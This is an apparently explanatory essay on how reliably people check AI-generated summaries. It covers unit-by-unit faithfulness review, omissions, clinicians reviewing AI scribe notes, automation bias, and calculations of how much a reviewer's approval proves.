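The models' own mistakes could make the mean fit better than the minimum even if every reviewer followed the strict rule. One false alarm reduces the minimum to 0 but barely changes the mean. If a model wrongly flagged 13% of sound sentences, a flawless summary of eight sentences would get no flags only about a third of the time.

Zhang and colleagues calculated how often a model could be wrong before this effect might explain their results. The limit was 17.5% of sentences for AggreFact-CNN and about 32% for AggreFact-Other, and any rate below 50% was acceptable for the other two collections. An annotator checked the models on 100 texts, and the models' error rates were all below these limits. The researchers write that the confidence intervals were also below the limits, but in their own figures the AggreFact-CNN intervals for all five models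 extend above 17.5%, in one case to 26%. The result for that collection is therefore less secure than they suggest.

A more basic problem is that HaluEval's labels for summaries come from how the summaries were produced, not from reviewers' verdicts. Li and colleagues had ChatGPT write plausible but false versions of news articles' published reference summaries, then labelled every reference summary faithful and every false version unfaithful. Their 30 human labellers judged a separate set of 5,000 answers to general requests. The 14% of "faithful" summaries that the models flagged therefore shows only that published reference summaries often contain unsupported material, including links and teasers for other articles. This could also explain why the mean fits better, since a good summary with a stray link at the end still has a high mean, although its minimum is 0.

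AggreFact-Other has a different weakness because few of its texts are summaries. More than half (357 of 644) come from a collection of answers to questions. Of the 61 sentences the annotator tried to check in that collection, 54% were fragments or too unclear to judge. AggreFact-Other's figure of 40% is the most striking in the table, but it is of little use as an estimate for summaries.

The results are mixed for the remaining two datasets, AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm. On DiverSumm, the minimum fitted better for three of the five models when the researchers used the models' confidence scores instead of their yes-or-no verdicts. Mixed results don't rule out that some reviewers averaged, though. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the two rules fitted DiverSumm equally well when 40% of the labels came from reviewers who averaged.

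For 300 of the summaries in AggreFact-CNN, annotators marked the individual words or phrases that were wrong, and a summary failed if it had any mark. For more than half of DiverSumm, annotators judged each sentence, and a summary passed only if most of them found every sentence consistent. These labels don't come from overall verdicts either, so if a summary passed despite an error, the annotators must have overlooked the error rather than noticed it and forgiven it because the rest was good.

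The correlations do not show whether reviewers miss false sentences or tolerate them, because they approve the summary in both cases. An organisation can find out by asking reviewers, after each approval, whether they noticed anything the source did not support. Clearer instructions about the strict rule should help those who did, while the others need a better way of finding errors.

Some of the study's best evidence comes from individual sentences that people had judged directly. Zhang and colleagues took 4,903 sentences from TofuEval, a collection of expert-checked dialogue summaries, and 5,367 from a similar collection, MSumBench. A model split each sentence into about five small claims, and the same five models judged every claim. The mean of a sentence's claim scores matched the human verdicts better than the minimum did in all ten comparisons.

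All five models flagged at least one claim in 13.9% of the approved TofuEval sentences and 9.8% of the approved MSumBench sentences. The researchers checked ten flagged sentences from each collection and confirmed errors in four from TofuEval and five from MSumBench, including the ones about the housing site, the military action and the sales tax. If those 20 sentences are typical, at least about 5% of the sentences that people had approved contained an error. At that rate, if errors are independent, a five-sentence summary would have more than a one in five chance of containing an error after a reviewer had approved every sentence.

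## Is it better to check a summary piece by piece?

Reviewers can approve a sentence that contains an error because one sentence may make four or five claims, and they may check only the ones that catch their attention. If they split the summary into smaller pieces and judge each one, they at least look at every claim. Few researchers used to work this way. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers from 2018 to 2022 on long summaries and found that people had evaluated such summaries in only 44. Reviewers judged whole summaries in 37 of the 44 and smaller parts in six.

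### The procedure

Unit-by-unit judgement has four steps:

1. Split the summary into content units. Krishna and colleagues cut sentences at conjunctions and punctuation marks, which usually produces clauses.
2. For each unit, find the passage in the source that bears on it.
3. Give a verdict and a short reason that refers to the passage.
4. Combine the verdicts.

When a summary is split into pieces, each condition should stay with the claim it limits. Splitting the first sentence of Summary C at the comma after "Among patients under 65" leaves "readmissions fell from 20% to 15% with the new drug" on its own. Without the age limit, that piece contains the same mistake as Summary A, so a reviewer who saw it alone would fail an accurate summary.

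Pronouns cause a similar problem, because nobody can check "they stopped early" without knowing who "they" are. One solution is to rewrite each unit so that it makes sense alone. Another is to show it with the sentences before it, as *ContextCheck* (2026) does with an AI checker. On three collections where sentences depend on their context, this checker beat the strongest alternatives by more than 10 points on a 100-point accuracy measure. On collections of single sentences, it was only 0.7 points ahead of checkers of similar size, so the context probably explains the larger lead.

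When two reviewers disagree, the written reasons from the third step show whether they read the statement differently or one of them overlooked a passage.

For the last step, Krishna and colleagues average the verdicts:

F = (F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ) / n

Here n is the number of units, and each Fᵢ is 1 if the source supports that unit and 0 if it doesn't. A model's score is the average of F over all its summaries. The same verdicts show whether a summary passes the strict rule, which requires F to be exactly 1, so an organisation can report both results without extra work.

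The formula gives every unit the same weight. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that some units matter more, and mention medical summaries, where a mistake about the patients, the treatment or the outcome is worse than most others. But they doubt that people in different fields, or even different readers, would agree on a set of weights.

### Steadier scores

Krishna and colleagues had freelancers judge 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical papers. People wrote some of the summaries, and small models that are now obsolete wrote the rest. Three reviewers rated each summary as a whole, and three gave a verdict on every unit. The researchers then measured the spread of the three scores for each summary as a standard deviation on a 100-point scale. For the stories, the spread was 18.5 points with whole-summary ratings and 6.8 with unit-by-unit verdicts. For the biomedical papers,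 it was 11.8 and 7.3. When the researchers stopped the models from copying long phrases out of the papers, the difference was smaller, with spreads of 11.7 and 9.3.

This improvement is partly arithmetic, because an average of many small verdicts varies less than one overall rating. Suppose a summary has 20 units. If one reviewer rejects the second and fifth, and another rejects the ninth and tenth, both give it 90% even though they don't agree on a single error. The whole-summary ratings for the biomedical papers also used a five-point scale, on which the smallest disagreement is at least 20 points out of 100.

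A better measure is how often reviewers gave the same verdict on the same unit. Lee and colleagues quote a kappa of 0.64 for this, which is respectable but far from perfect. Reviewers who agree may still have missed errors, as the freelancers in *STORYSUMM* showed.

Both methods rank the summarising systems in the same order, so an organisation that only wants to know which model is best might use whole-summary ratings, although it would need more of them to be equally sure. Unit-by-unit verdicts show where the errors are, which makes them more useful when somebody has to correct the summaries.

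Piece-by-piece checks can also reward copying, because copied text is nearly always faithful, even if it makes a poor summary. One model took 87% of its two-word sequences straight from the biomedical papers, compared with 54% for the human-written abstracts, and it scored higher than the abstracts did. When copying was limited, the human-written abstracts scored higher.

### Saving time

Checking every unit is slow, so Krishna and colleagues calculated what would have happened if each reviewer had judged only a random half of the units. They compared the resulting ranking of the summaries with the ranking from the full check using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was between 0.78 and 0.89, which means that about 89% to 95% of pairs of summaries stayed in the same order, assuming no ties. The spread between reviewers grew by 30% to 40%.

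This shortcut worked because the summaries contained many errors, and the researchers warn that it may fail when errors are rare. If a summary has only one unsupported unit, a reviewer who checks a random half of the units will skip it half the time, and three reviewers with independently chosen halves will all skip it one time in eight. Current models make fewer errors than the models in this experiment, so an organisation that applies the strict rule should have someone check every unit.

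Finding the relevant passage is the most time-consuming part of judging faithfulness, according to Ding and colleagues, but Krishna and colleagues found almost no benefit from highlighting likely passages in the source. They planted wrong names and reversed statements in 50 units from human summaries of the stories and left another 50 units unchanged. Reviewers judged 93% of the units correctly without highlights and 92% with them, whether software or the researchers had chosen the passages. These planted errors may have been easier to spot than a model's own. The median time per unit was 41 seconds without highlights and 48 with the software's. Highlights saved time only on the first five units of a summary, before reviewers had got to know the story.

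Afterwards, the researchers asked five of the reviewers who had checked the models' summaries whether the highlights were useful. Four said sometimes and one said yes. The highlights helped most when a summary was largely correct or copied its source closely, which is when a reviewer needs the least help. Highlights can't show that a statement has no support in the source, so the reviewer has to search the rest of the document before rejecting the statement. Most of the five used keyword searches, which worked well for names but less well for ideas that the source might express in other words.

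### When the source is a whole book

Searching is hardest when the source is very long. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) avoided paying people to read whole books by recruiting 14 freelancers who had already read one or more recent books for pleasure. The 26 books, nearly all novels, average about 121,000 tokens (word fragments), or very roughly 90,000 words. Most were new enough that the models had probably not seen existing summaries of them.

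Five models summarised each book, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims, rewriting each one so that it made sense alone. The researchers checked a sample of 100 claims and found none that distorted the summary it came from. But in 20 summaries they checked for gaps, GPT-4 had skipped 3.8% of the sentences, mostly vague ones about intrigue or danger. A reader who knew the book then labelled each claim, explained the label and quoted evidence where possible.

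| Model | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful | Could not verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 90.9% | 6.7% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4 | 78.2% | 16.0% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77.6% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.5% | 13.1% | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Mixtral | 68.7% | 17.2% | 11.5% | 2.7% |

These models are all out of date. The comparison also wasn't quite even, because Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo worked through the books in very large sections, while the other three summarised short passages and then merged the results.

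Hardly any of the summaries would have passed the strict rule. Kim and colleagues report four entirely faithful summaries out of 130 in one place and five in another. Of the four they break down by model, two came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and none from Claude 3 Opus, which had by far the best average. With only four cases, this could be chance, or the readers of those books may have been lenient.

The work cost $5,200, or $40 per summary. Each reader got $200 for judging the five summaries of a book, which took about 11 hours. These figures leave out the time they had already spent reading the book, so an organisation whose staff don't know the source would pay much more.

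Knowing the whole book mattered because many errors did not contradict any particular sentence. Kim and colleagues classified 205 unfaithful claims and found that readers had to reason indirectly to refute about half of them. One summary of the novel *Yellowface* claims that Patricia Liu confronts June about selling her daughter's manuscript. She never does in the book, but no passage states this. In another summary, a father pressures his son to join the family business. The reader objected that the father bribes people to get the son his dream job. A third summary describes a largely linear story as non-linear, which can be refuted only by the order of events across the whole book.

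For claims like these, a reviewer can't complete the second step by pointing to a passage. The readers had no evidence to quote for or against 107 of the 3,158 claims. A reviewer could instead write down which chapters they checked or which terms they searched for, so a colleague can judge whether the search was thorough enough.

The labels are open to some doubt because most books had only one reader. For two books, a second reader judged 115 of the same claims and agreed with the first on 91% of them (a kappa of 0.62). According to the instructions, readers also wouldn't need to reread the book for most claims, so they relied partly on memory, which a misleading summary can alter. Having to quote evidence should have prevented some mistakes.

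### What a list of true statements can hide

Splitting a summary into units only helps reviewers check what the summary contains. Every unit of Summary C passes, for example, although the summary leaves out the side effects.

Kim and colleagues found the same problem in their book summaries when they also asked readers to comment on each list of claims as a whole. Readers complained of omissions in 52% of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus, though about nine in ten of its claims were faithful. For the other models, the figure was between 65% and 85%. These percentages are probably too low, since the readers didn't try to list everything that was missing.

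Readers also criticised the order of events in at least a third of every model's summaries. A reviewer who checks each event separately will miss this kind of error, because two events can each be true to the book even when the summary puts them in the wrong order. Readers often complained about emphasis too. At least a fifth of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus dwelt on the end of the book at the expense of its beginning. Another model's summary described whom the author thanks in the acknowledgements, which may be accurate but doesn't help someone who wants to know the plot.

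True statements placed side by side can also suggest something false. In the drug-trial example, the human summary H mentions the two hospitals that stopped early over side effects, then states in the next sentence that the committee wants a further trial. Many readers would assume that the committee wants the trial because of the side effects, but the report gives no reason. All of H's units still pass, because none of them states that connection.

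After checking the units, a reviewer can look for this by rereading the whole summary, writing down what a reader would conclude from it, and checking those conclusions against the source as extra units. For H, the reviewer would add "the committee wants a further trial because of the side effects" and mark it unsupported.

### Checking from the source to the summary

To find omissions, the reviewer has to start from the source. Lee and colleagues did this with lists of key facts, short statements that each contain one important piece of information. GPT-4 Turbo drafted a list for each source, and three other models removed the facts that most of them rejected. People then confirmed that each remaining fact was important, correct and relevant, and matched it to every summary sentence from which a reader could infer it.

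The drug-trial report has five facts. If all of them count as key, the check of Summary C looks like this:

| Key fact | Can a reader infer it from C? |
|---|---|
| Readmissions fell from 20% to 15% in patients under 65 | yes |
| Older patients saw no difference | no |
| Two of the nine hospitals stopped early over side effects | no |
| The committee wants a further trial before any decision | yes |
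| The drug's maker paid for the trial | no |

C's faithfulness is 100%, because both its sentences are correct. Its conciseness is also 100%, because both convey a key fact. But its completeness is only 40%, because it includes two of the five key facts. A reviewer who read only the first two scores would think C was excellent.

Reviewers could disagree about whether the summary covers the older patients. The phrase "Among patients under 65" hints that other patients did worse, but a reader couldn't tell whether they improved less, didn't improve or weren't in the trial. Reviewers in Lee and colleagues' study made many such judgments, and their agreement on whether a sentence conveyed a fact was moderate (an alpha of 0.58).

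Nine models averaged 91.1% for faithfulness, 76.2% for conciseness and 50.4% for completeness. For long documents other than conversations, faithfulness was 93.1% and completeness only 31.7%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may omit less. The researchers had also chosen sources that seemed likely to make models invent content, which probably lowered the faithfulness scores. Even so, a reviewer who only checked each claim in a summary against the source would have found few errors and missed the models' main weakness, omission.

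A low completeness score doesn't always mean a summary is faulty, since every summary omits something. Lee and colleagues counted all key facts equally, although they acknowledge that some matter more. In the trial report, the side effects and the payment each count for a fifth of the score. An organisation could use Pyramid weights instead, or mark the facts a summary must include and fail any candidate that lacks one. C would fail this test because it omits the side effects, whatever its overall percentage.

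Much also depends on who writes the list. The people in this study approved 2,509 of the 2,673 facts the models proposed, or 94%, but they weren't asked to add any. If the drafting model left a warning off the list, no summary could lose marks for omitting it. A safer method is to have someone who knows what the summary is for write the list from the source before seeing any candidate summaries.

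### Statements that are neither right nor wrong

Small units make some decisions easier, but others remain difficult however finely a reviewer splits the text. Ding and colleagues used seven labels instead of two when they judged the sentences in their collection:

| Label | When it applies | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | the source contains an equivalent of everything in the sentence | 61% |
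| Implicitly supported | the sentence follows from the source, which doesn't state it outright | 13% |
| Out-dependent | the sentence follows only if the reader adds outside knowledge | 9% |
| Ambiguous | the label changes with how one reads the sentence or the source | under 1% |
| Fabricated | neither the source nor outside knowledge supports the sentence | 12% |
| Contradicting | the sentence conflicts with the source | about 3% |
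| No fact | the sentence makes no claim, such as an offer of more information | the rest |

An article about Eugene, the American city chosen to host the 2021 athletics world championships, provides an example of implicit support. It mentions that Osaka "was also awarded" the 2007 championships without a bidding process. A model's summary of the article says this wasn't the first time the championships had been awarded without bidding. The article doesn't state this directly, but it follows from the dates.

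A sentence can be ambiguous because a phrase in it could attach to more than one part. One summary describes a Chinese chemical plant that "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source supports this if 2007 is the year of the protests, but not if it is the year of the move. Summary A's claim about the committee is also ambiguous, but a reviewer can reject it without choosing between the readings, because neither is faithful.

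How an organisation treats the borderline labels can change a model's result considerably. Ding and colleagues labelled 6% of GPT-5's sentences unfaithful and another 16% out-dependent or ambiguous. GPT-5's fault rate is therefore 22% if the borderline sentences count as faults and 6% if they don't. It is best to decide how to count them before the review starts, or to report both figures.

The extra labels haven't been shown to make reviewers more consistent. Two graduate students annotated the sentences and reviewed each other's work, but Ding and colleagues do not report how often the two agreed. Any reviewer could still copy the rules for justifying a label. For an out-dependent sentence, the annotators had to link to a reliable source for the outside knowledge. For an unfaithful one, they had to cite evidence from the document and explain their reasoning.

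Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026) propose recording how a source supports each statement, for example by deduction, as well as whether it does. They have not yet tested this with annotators.

Another way to handle a doubtful statement is to rewrite it. Subbiah and colleagues argue in *Is the Top Still Spinning?* that forcing a yes-or-no verdict on ambiguous claims makes evaluation less reliable. When a model rewrote such claims, annotators' agreement about faithfulness rose by 21 percentage points, though this doesn't show whether the original sentences were faithful.

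A human reviewer can do the same by writing the smallest change that would make a statement clearly correct. Subbiah and colleagues treat the amount of rewriting as a measure of how doubtful a sentence is, but a small edit can correct a serious error. Changing "causes" to "may cause" adds one word, and Summary A's first statement only needs "in patients under 65" added. The reviewer should therefore judge an edit by whether it would change what the reader does, not by its length.

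## What happens when one busy professional is the only check?

Most of the reviewers in these studies were paid, had clear instructions and had no other work waiting. A doctor who signs a machine-written note also has patients to see, and the next person to read the note may be another doctor who acts on it. Lawyers, social workers and civil servants face the same problem, but most of the evidence comes from medicine.

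A hospital that relies on a doctor's signature assumes that the doctor can find the errors and actually does the review. *From authoring to editing*, a proposal for training junior doctors to use AI scribes, argues that published studies support neither assumption. Those studies have mostly measured how much time the scribes save and how burdened doctors feel.

### How much do professionals say they check?

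In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed staff at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, and its affiliated medical university. They invited 315 doctors, nurses and public health specialists and analysed 126 responses. Fifty-six respondents used generative AI for clinical documents at least once a week. Most used ChatGPT, typically for referral letters, discharge letters and discharge summaries.

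On average, regular users estimated that they checked 70% of the AI's outputs line by line before putting them into the record, though their estimates varied widely. Almost two thirds (36 of the 56) had found an error that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment or safety.

People who trusted the AI more tended to check less (a correlation of −0.31). Those who had found a serious error reported checking 74% of outputs, compared with 64% for those who had not. Trust may lead people to check less, and finding an error may lead them to check more. But people who check more also have more chances to find errors, and people who rarely check may keep trusting the AI because they never see its mistakes. A single survey can't separate these explanations.

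The users' average trust in AI's accuracy was only 44 on a scale of 0 to 100, and 73% worried about factual errors. They skipped some checks anyway, perhaps because they had too little time.

These are self-reports, and people may remember their habits as better than they are. Those interested in AI may also have been more likely to respond. The 70% is a share of people, so if the heaviest users check least, the share of documents checked is lower. "Line by line" is ambiguous, because a doctor could read every line of a discharge summary without opening the patient's record and honestly report having verified it. Most importantly, the survey can't show how many errors reached patients' records.

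### Planted errors in messages to patients

Researchers can count missed errors if they know in advance where the errors are. In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care* (2025), Biro and colleagues had primary care doctors review AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Some drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. The medical news service Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 participants did not adequately address the errors, which implies that about 20 doctors took part.

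The exact rate is uncertain because there were so few doctors. The simulation could also have made them less careful, since no real patient was at risk, or more careful, since they knew researchers would see their work. A doctor who left an error in a reply may have noticed it and thought it unimportant. Even so, a rate of two in three is high for people working within their own field.

### Who removed the errors from dictated notes?

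O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) report a much more encouraging figure in *For the record*, their review of research on AI scribes. They write that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A reader could easily take this as evidence that a doctor's review removes most errors from an AI draft.

The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which studied 217 notes that doctors at two American health care organisations dictated in 2016. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own transcripts from the recordings and compared every version of each note with those transcripts. They called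 an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care, including indirectly through billing or legal cases.

| Version | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors in total |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

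A transcriptionist reviewed each note before the doctor did, and most of the improvement came from that first review. The number of notes with a significant error fell by 106 after the transcriptionist's review and by another 15 after the doctor's.

The doctors' review removed roughly half of the errors that the transcriptionists had left. If the doctors had been the only check and had still removed half, about 240 of the original 468 errors would have remained, or more than one per note. They might have done better, because the transcriptionists had presumably already removed the easiest errors. But the raw drafts averaged almost 38 errors of all kinds, and a doctor who had to correct that many could have done worse.

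Some doctors seem to have barely looked at the notes before signing them. Where a recording was unintelligible, the transcriptionist left a blank with question marks for the doctor to fill in. These blanks are much easier to notice than a wrong word in a sensible sentence, yet sixteen of the signed notes (7.4%) still had the question marks. In three of those notes, the missing word was clinically significant.

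The study's findings may also not apply to AI-written summaries, because speech recognition makes different errors. It often produces an odd word, such as "grown mass" for "groin mass", and the doctor who dictated the note knows the intended wording. Some errors are less obvious, as when the software inserted "no" before "distal biliary obstruction". A language model selects and rewords the content, so its note can be wrong without containing any odd words.

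AI scribes can make both kinds of error, because they start with speech recognition. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch-language draft in which *pantoprazole*, a drug for stomach acid, became *plantenzorg*, or "plant care". In another case, a patient mentioned their cancer history to a cardiologist, and the draft included advice to continue chemotherapy. A doctor would probably notice and correct the first error, but the second could pass as normal medical advice.

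### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), where 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with the help of what they thought was an AI system. The researchers had actually chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

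| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience partly protected radiologists from wrong suggestions. The most experienced resisted them more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still misclassified more than half of the mammograms that came with one. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings on brain scans strongly influenced inexperienced readers but didn't change how often very experienced readers called a scan normal. That study had only nine readers, so it doesn't show that experts are immune.

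The gaps in the mammogram study are probably larger than the harm from wrong suggestions alone. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers did not test the radiologists without AI, so some of each gap may come from the help of correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, adds that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far more than radiologists would see from real systems.

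In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), 259 clinicians made significantly less accurate treatment decisions when they saw inaccurate AI predictions than when they saw no AI predictions.

Reading images is only an analogy for checking summaries. A radiologist gives one verdict on a picture that is in full view. A doctor who signs a note has a harder task because they are approving dozens of statements, often without the recording or the full record open. But a doctor who was at the consultation can check the note against their memory of what the patient said, while a radiologist has no such memory to help them spot a wrong suggestion.

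Written cases are a closer comparison. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI received a language model's suggestions on six cases. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the suggestions given to about half the doctors, and these doctors reasoned less accurately than the others. The course therefore didn't prevent the bias. It may have reduced it, but the trial can't show whether it did because every participant had taken the course.

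Dratsch told RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, that automation bias may decrease if users feel accountable for their decisions. Signing a note makes a doctor at least formally accountable for it, but some doctors in Zhou and colleagues' study signed notes with the blanks still in them.

### Time saved and time spent checking

People use AI drafts mainly to save time, and careful checking uses up some of the time saved. In simulations that O'Kane and colleagues reviewed, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. That isn't long enough for the full procedure described earlier. Krishna and colleagues' freelancers needed 41 seconds per content unit, so a note with 20 units would take almost 14 minutes at that rate. A doctor who has just seen the patient should be faster, but probably not three times as fast for every note.

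Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day and would take six minutes to write each note herself. If she edits AI drafts for 4.5 minutes each, she saves half an hour a day. If she spends two minutes on each, she saves 80 minutes, but that is about enough time to read a 500-word note once, without looking anything up. In a study that measured only time, the second result would look better.

Measurements of time saved vary widely. The cardiology clinic behind *Transforming Cardiology with AI* saw documentation time fall by about 30% per visit in its first evaluation. In a trial of two commercial scribes that O´Kane and colleagues describe, only one saved time compared with usual practice, and the savings were modest. Clinicians quoted in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology* said that editing and proofreading sometimes offset the time saved. C4TBH's *AI drafts for patient portal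 replies* reports that an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care clinics found that AI drafts could also add editing work.

The regular users in the Romanian survey thought AI saved them 26 minutes a day. But after Stoiacovici and colleagues adjusted for other differences between users and non-users, the two groups did not differ clearly in how burdensome they found their paperwork. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

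AI can also give the reviewer more to check. In several of the studies that O'Kane and colleagues reviewed, notes became longer after clinicians adopted AI scribes, while the clinicians typed a smaller share of the text themselves. An organisation that introduces AI drafts should therefore set aside time for review before it counts the savings.

### Omissions at the moment of signing

When a doctor signs a note, the source that would reveal an omission may no longer be available. If nobody kept the recording of the consultation, the doctor has to remember what the patient said, which is harder after a delay. In Zhou and colleagues' study, half the notes were signed more than 23 hours after the transcriptionist returned them, and the average delay was over four days.

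Omissions may also be more common than inventions. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which AI notes omitted relevant content from 3.45% of transcript sentences, while 1.47% of note sentences were invented. Reviewers classed 16.7% of the omissions and 44% of the inventions as serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. The first two percentages can't be compared directly because one is a share of the transcript and the other a share of the notes. But for a 200-sentence conversation and a 40-sentence note, these rates give about seven omissions, one of them serious, and fewer than one invention.

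Omissions therefore seem likely to be the hardest errors to catch at signing, but the only direct comparison here doesn't support this. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation caught between a quarter and a third of both the omissions and the factual errors. This may be because a patient's message is short enough to reread while checking the reply, and a doctor who knows that a symptom calls for an urgent appointment will expect the reply to mention one. Doctors have less of this help after a long consultation. The study also had only about 20 doctors, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

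When a machine fails to mention something, readers can become worse at finding it themselves. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% without AI. Like the mammogram study, this experiment used images and included far more machine errors than usual. But a doctor who reads a note that looks complete may likewise stop trying to remember what else the patient said.

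Before opening the draft, even a busy doctor can list the essential points, such as a new allergy, a changed dose or a test to arrange. Making this list takes much less than 14 minutes.

### When it makes sense to check only part

Incomplete checking isn't always careless, since a drug dose needs closer reading than a hospital's standard closing paragraph. Stoiacovici and colleagues acknowledge that experienced users may check the passages where they expect errors and skim the rest, and that their survey can't distinguish this from complacency.

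Developers can sometimes design a system so that reviewers can safely check only part of its output. In *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, Pakull, Bender and colleagues (2026) had models explain cancer specialists' recommendations to patients in plain German. Software fixed the structure of each document, so doctors had to review only the parts that the model had written.

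Seven oncologists found errors in only 16% of the paragraphs they annotated, but the errors were spread widely enough that 15 of the 50 documents contained at least one that could have harmed a patient. Spot checks could miss such errors, so the paragraphs still needed careful review.

Selective checking works only if reviewers know where the serious errors are. Suppose 100 notes contain ten serious errors, eight of them in the sections on drugs and follow-up. A doctor who skims everything and notices half the errors will catch five. If she spends the same time on those two sections and notices three quarters of the errors there, she will catch six. But if those sections contain only five of the ten errors, she will catch about four, fewer than if she had skimmed everything.

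Personal experience is a poor guide to where errors occur in machine summaries. A doctor who checks only drug doses will find only wrong doses, which will seem to confirm that errors occur in doses.

Published audits differ widely in the share of errors that are omissions. *One note in three* (2026) audited 565 notes from three commercial AI scribes and found that omissions made up 23% of the errors. In other audits, the share ranged from 54% to 86%. Much of the difference may come from the method. In *One note in three*, changing only the AI reviewers' instructions raised the share of suspected errors they confirmed from 9.3% to 79%.

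The most common types of error can also change with the software or after an earlier check. When Pakull and colleagues added an example text to the model's prompt, the most common errors changed from language errors to factual ones, though the comparison was small. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the most frequent subject of medical errors changed from drugs in the raw transcripts to diagnoses after the transcriptionists had finished.

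An organisation that wants its staff to check selectively therefore needs to audit its own documents. Somebody other than the person who signed them should compare a random sample with the sources, including the sections that staff normally skip, and record where the serious errors and omissions occur. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot of manageable size, in which doctors rated the errors in 356 of 7,545 AI-drafted notes by how much harm they could cause. The organisation would need to repeat the audit whenever it changed the model, the prompt or the type of document.

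## How much can one reviewer's verdict prove?

How much a reviewer's approval proves depends on how often the model's summaries are flawed, meaning that they fail the strict rule, and on what share of the flawed ones the reviewer catches. Organisations rarely know either number in advance, but they can assume plausible values and work out how much an approval would prove.

### Approving a single summary

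If 20 of 100 summaries are flawed, and a reviewer catches 60% of those and never fails a sound one, the reviewer catches 12 flawed summaries and approves the other 8 along with the 80 sound ones. So 8 of the 88 approved summaries (9%) are still flawed. The 60% is close to the 58% that the freelancers in *STORYSUMM* caught, but the 20% and the assumption that the reviewer never fails a sound summary are only for illustration.

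If p is the share of summaries that are flawed and d is the detection rate, the share of approved summaries that are flawed is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

The result varies a great deal with both numbers:

| Flawed before review (assumed) | Still flawed if the reviewer catches one third | … catches 60% | … catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.4% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 14.3% | 9.1% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 40.0% | 28.6% | 9.1% |

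The doctors who reviewed draft replies to patients caught about one third of the faulty ones. At that rate, approval lowers the risk of a flaw only from 20% to 14%. Approval was even less reliable in *STORYSUMM*, where most of the summaries were flawed. There were flaws in 41% of the summaries that the freelancers passed and 32% of those that the experts passed.

False alarms make approvals only slightly less reliable. If the reviewer also rejects 10% of the sound summaries, 8 of the 80 approved summaries are flawed, which is 10% instead of 9%. But rejections become much less reliable, because 8 of the 20 rejected summaries are now sound.

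### Approving a whole sample

Suppose a reviewer checks 30 randomly chosen summaries and finds no flaws. If the reviewer misses nothing, a model with flaw rate p has a (1 − p)³⁰ chance of producing this result. At a flaw rate of 9.5%, that chance is 5%. Statisticians call 9.5% the 95% upper limit, because a model with any higher rate would pass this test less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of summaries gives a quick approximation, here 10%.

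The upper limit on the flaw rate is higher if the reviewer misses some flaws. If the flaw rate is p and the reviewer catches 60% of flaws, the chance of an objection to any one summary is 0.6p, so the limit rises from 9.5% to 9.5% / 0.6, or about 16%. Thirty approvals in a row are therefore compatible with a flaw in nearly one summary in six. If the reviewer catches a third of flaws, the limit is about 29%.

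The same calculation shows how many summaries a reviewer would have to approve, without a single objection, to support a stronger claim:

| Flaw rate to rule out | Reviewer misses nothing | Reviewer catches 60% | Reviewer catches one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 49 | 89 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 99 | 179 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 498 | 898 |

These figures apply only to summaries like the ones in the sample. The thirty reports were short and tidy, so they are weak evidence of how the model handles long, messy ones.

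If the reviewer does object to some summaries, the organisation can correct the raw count. Let q be the share of summaries that the reviewer fails and f the share of sound summaries that the reviewer fails by mistake. The estimated flaw rate is then

p = (q − f) / (d − f)

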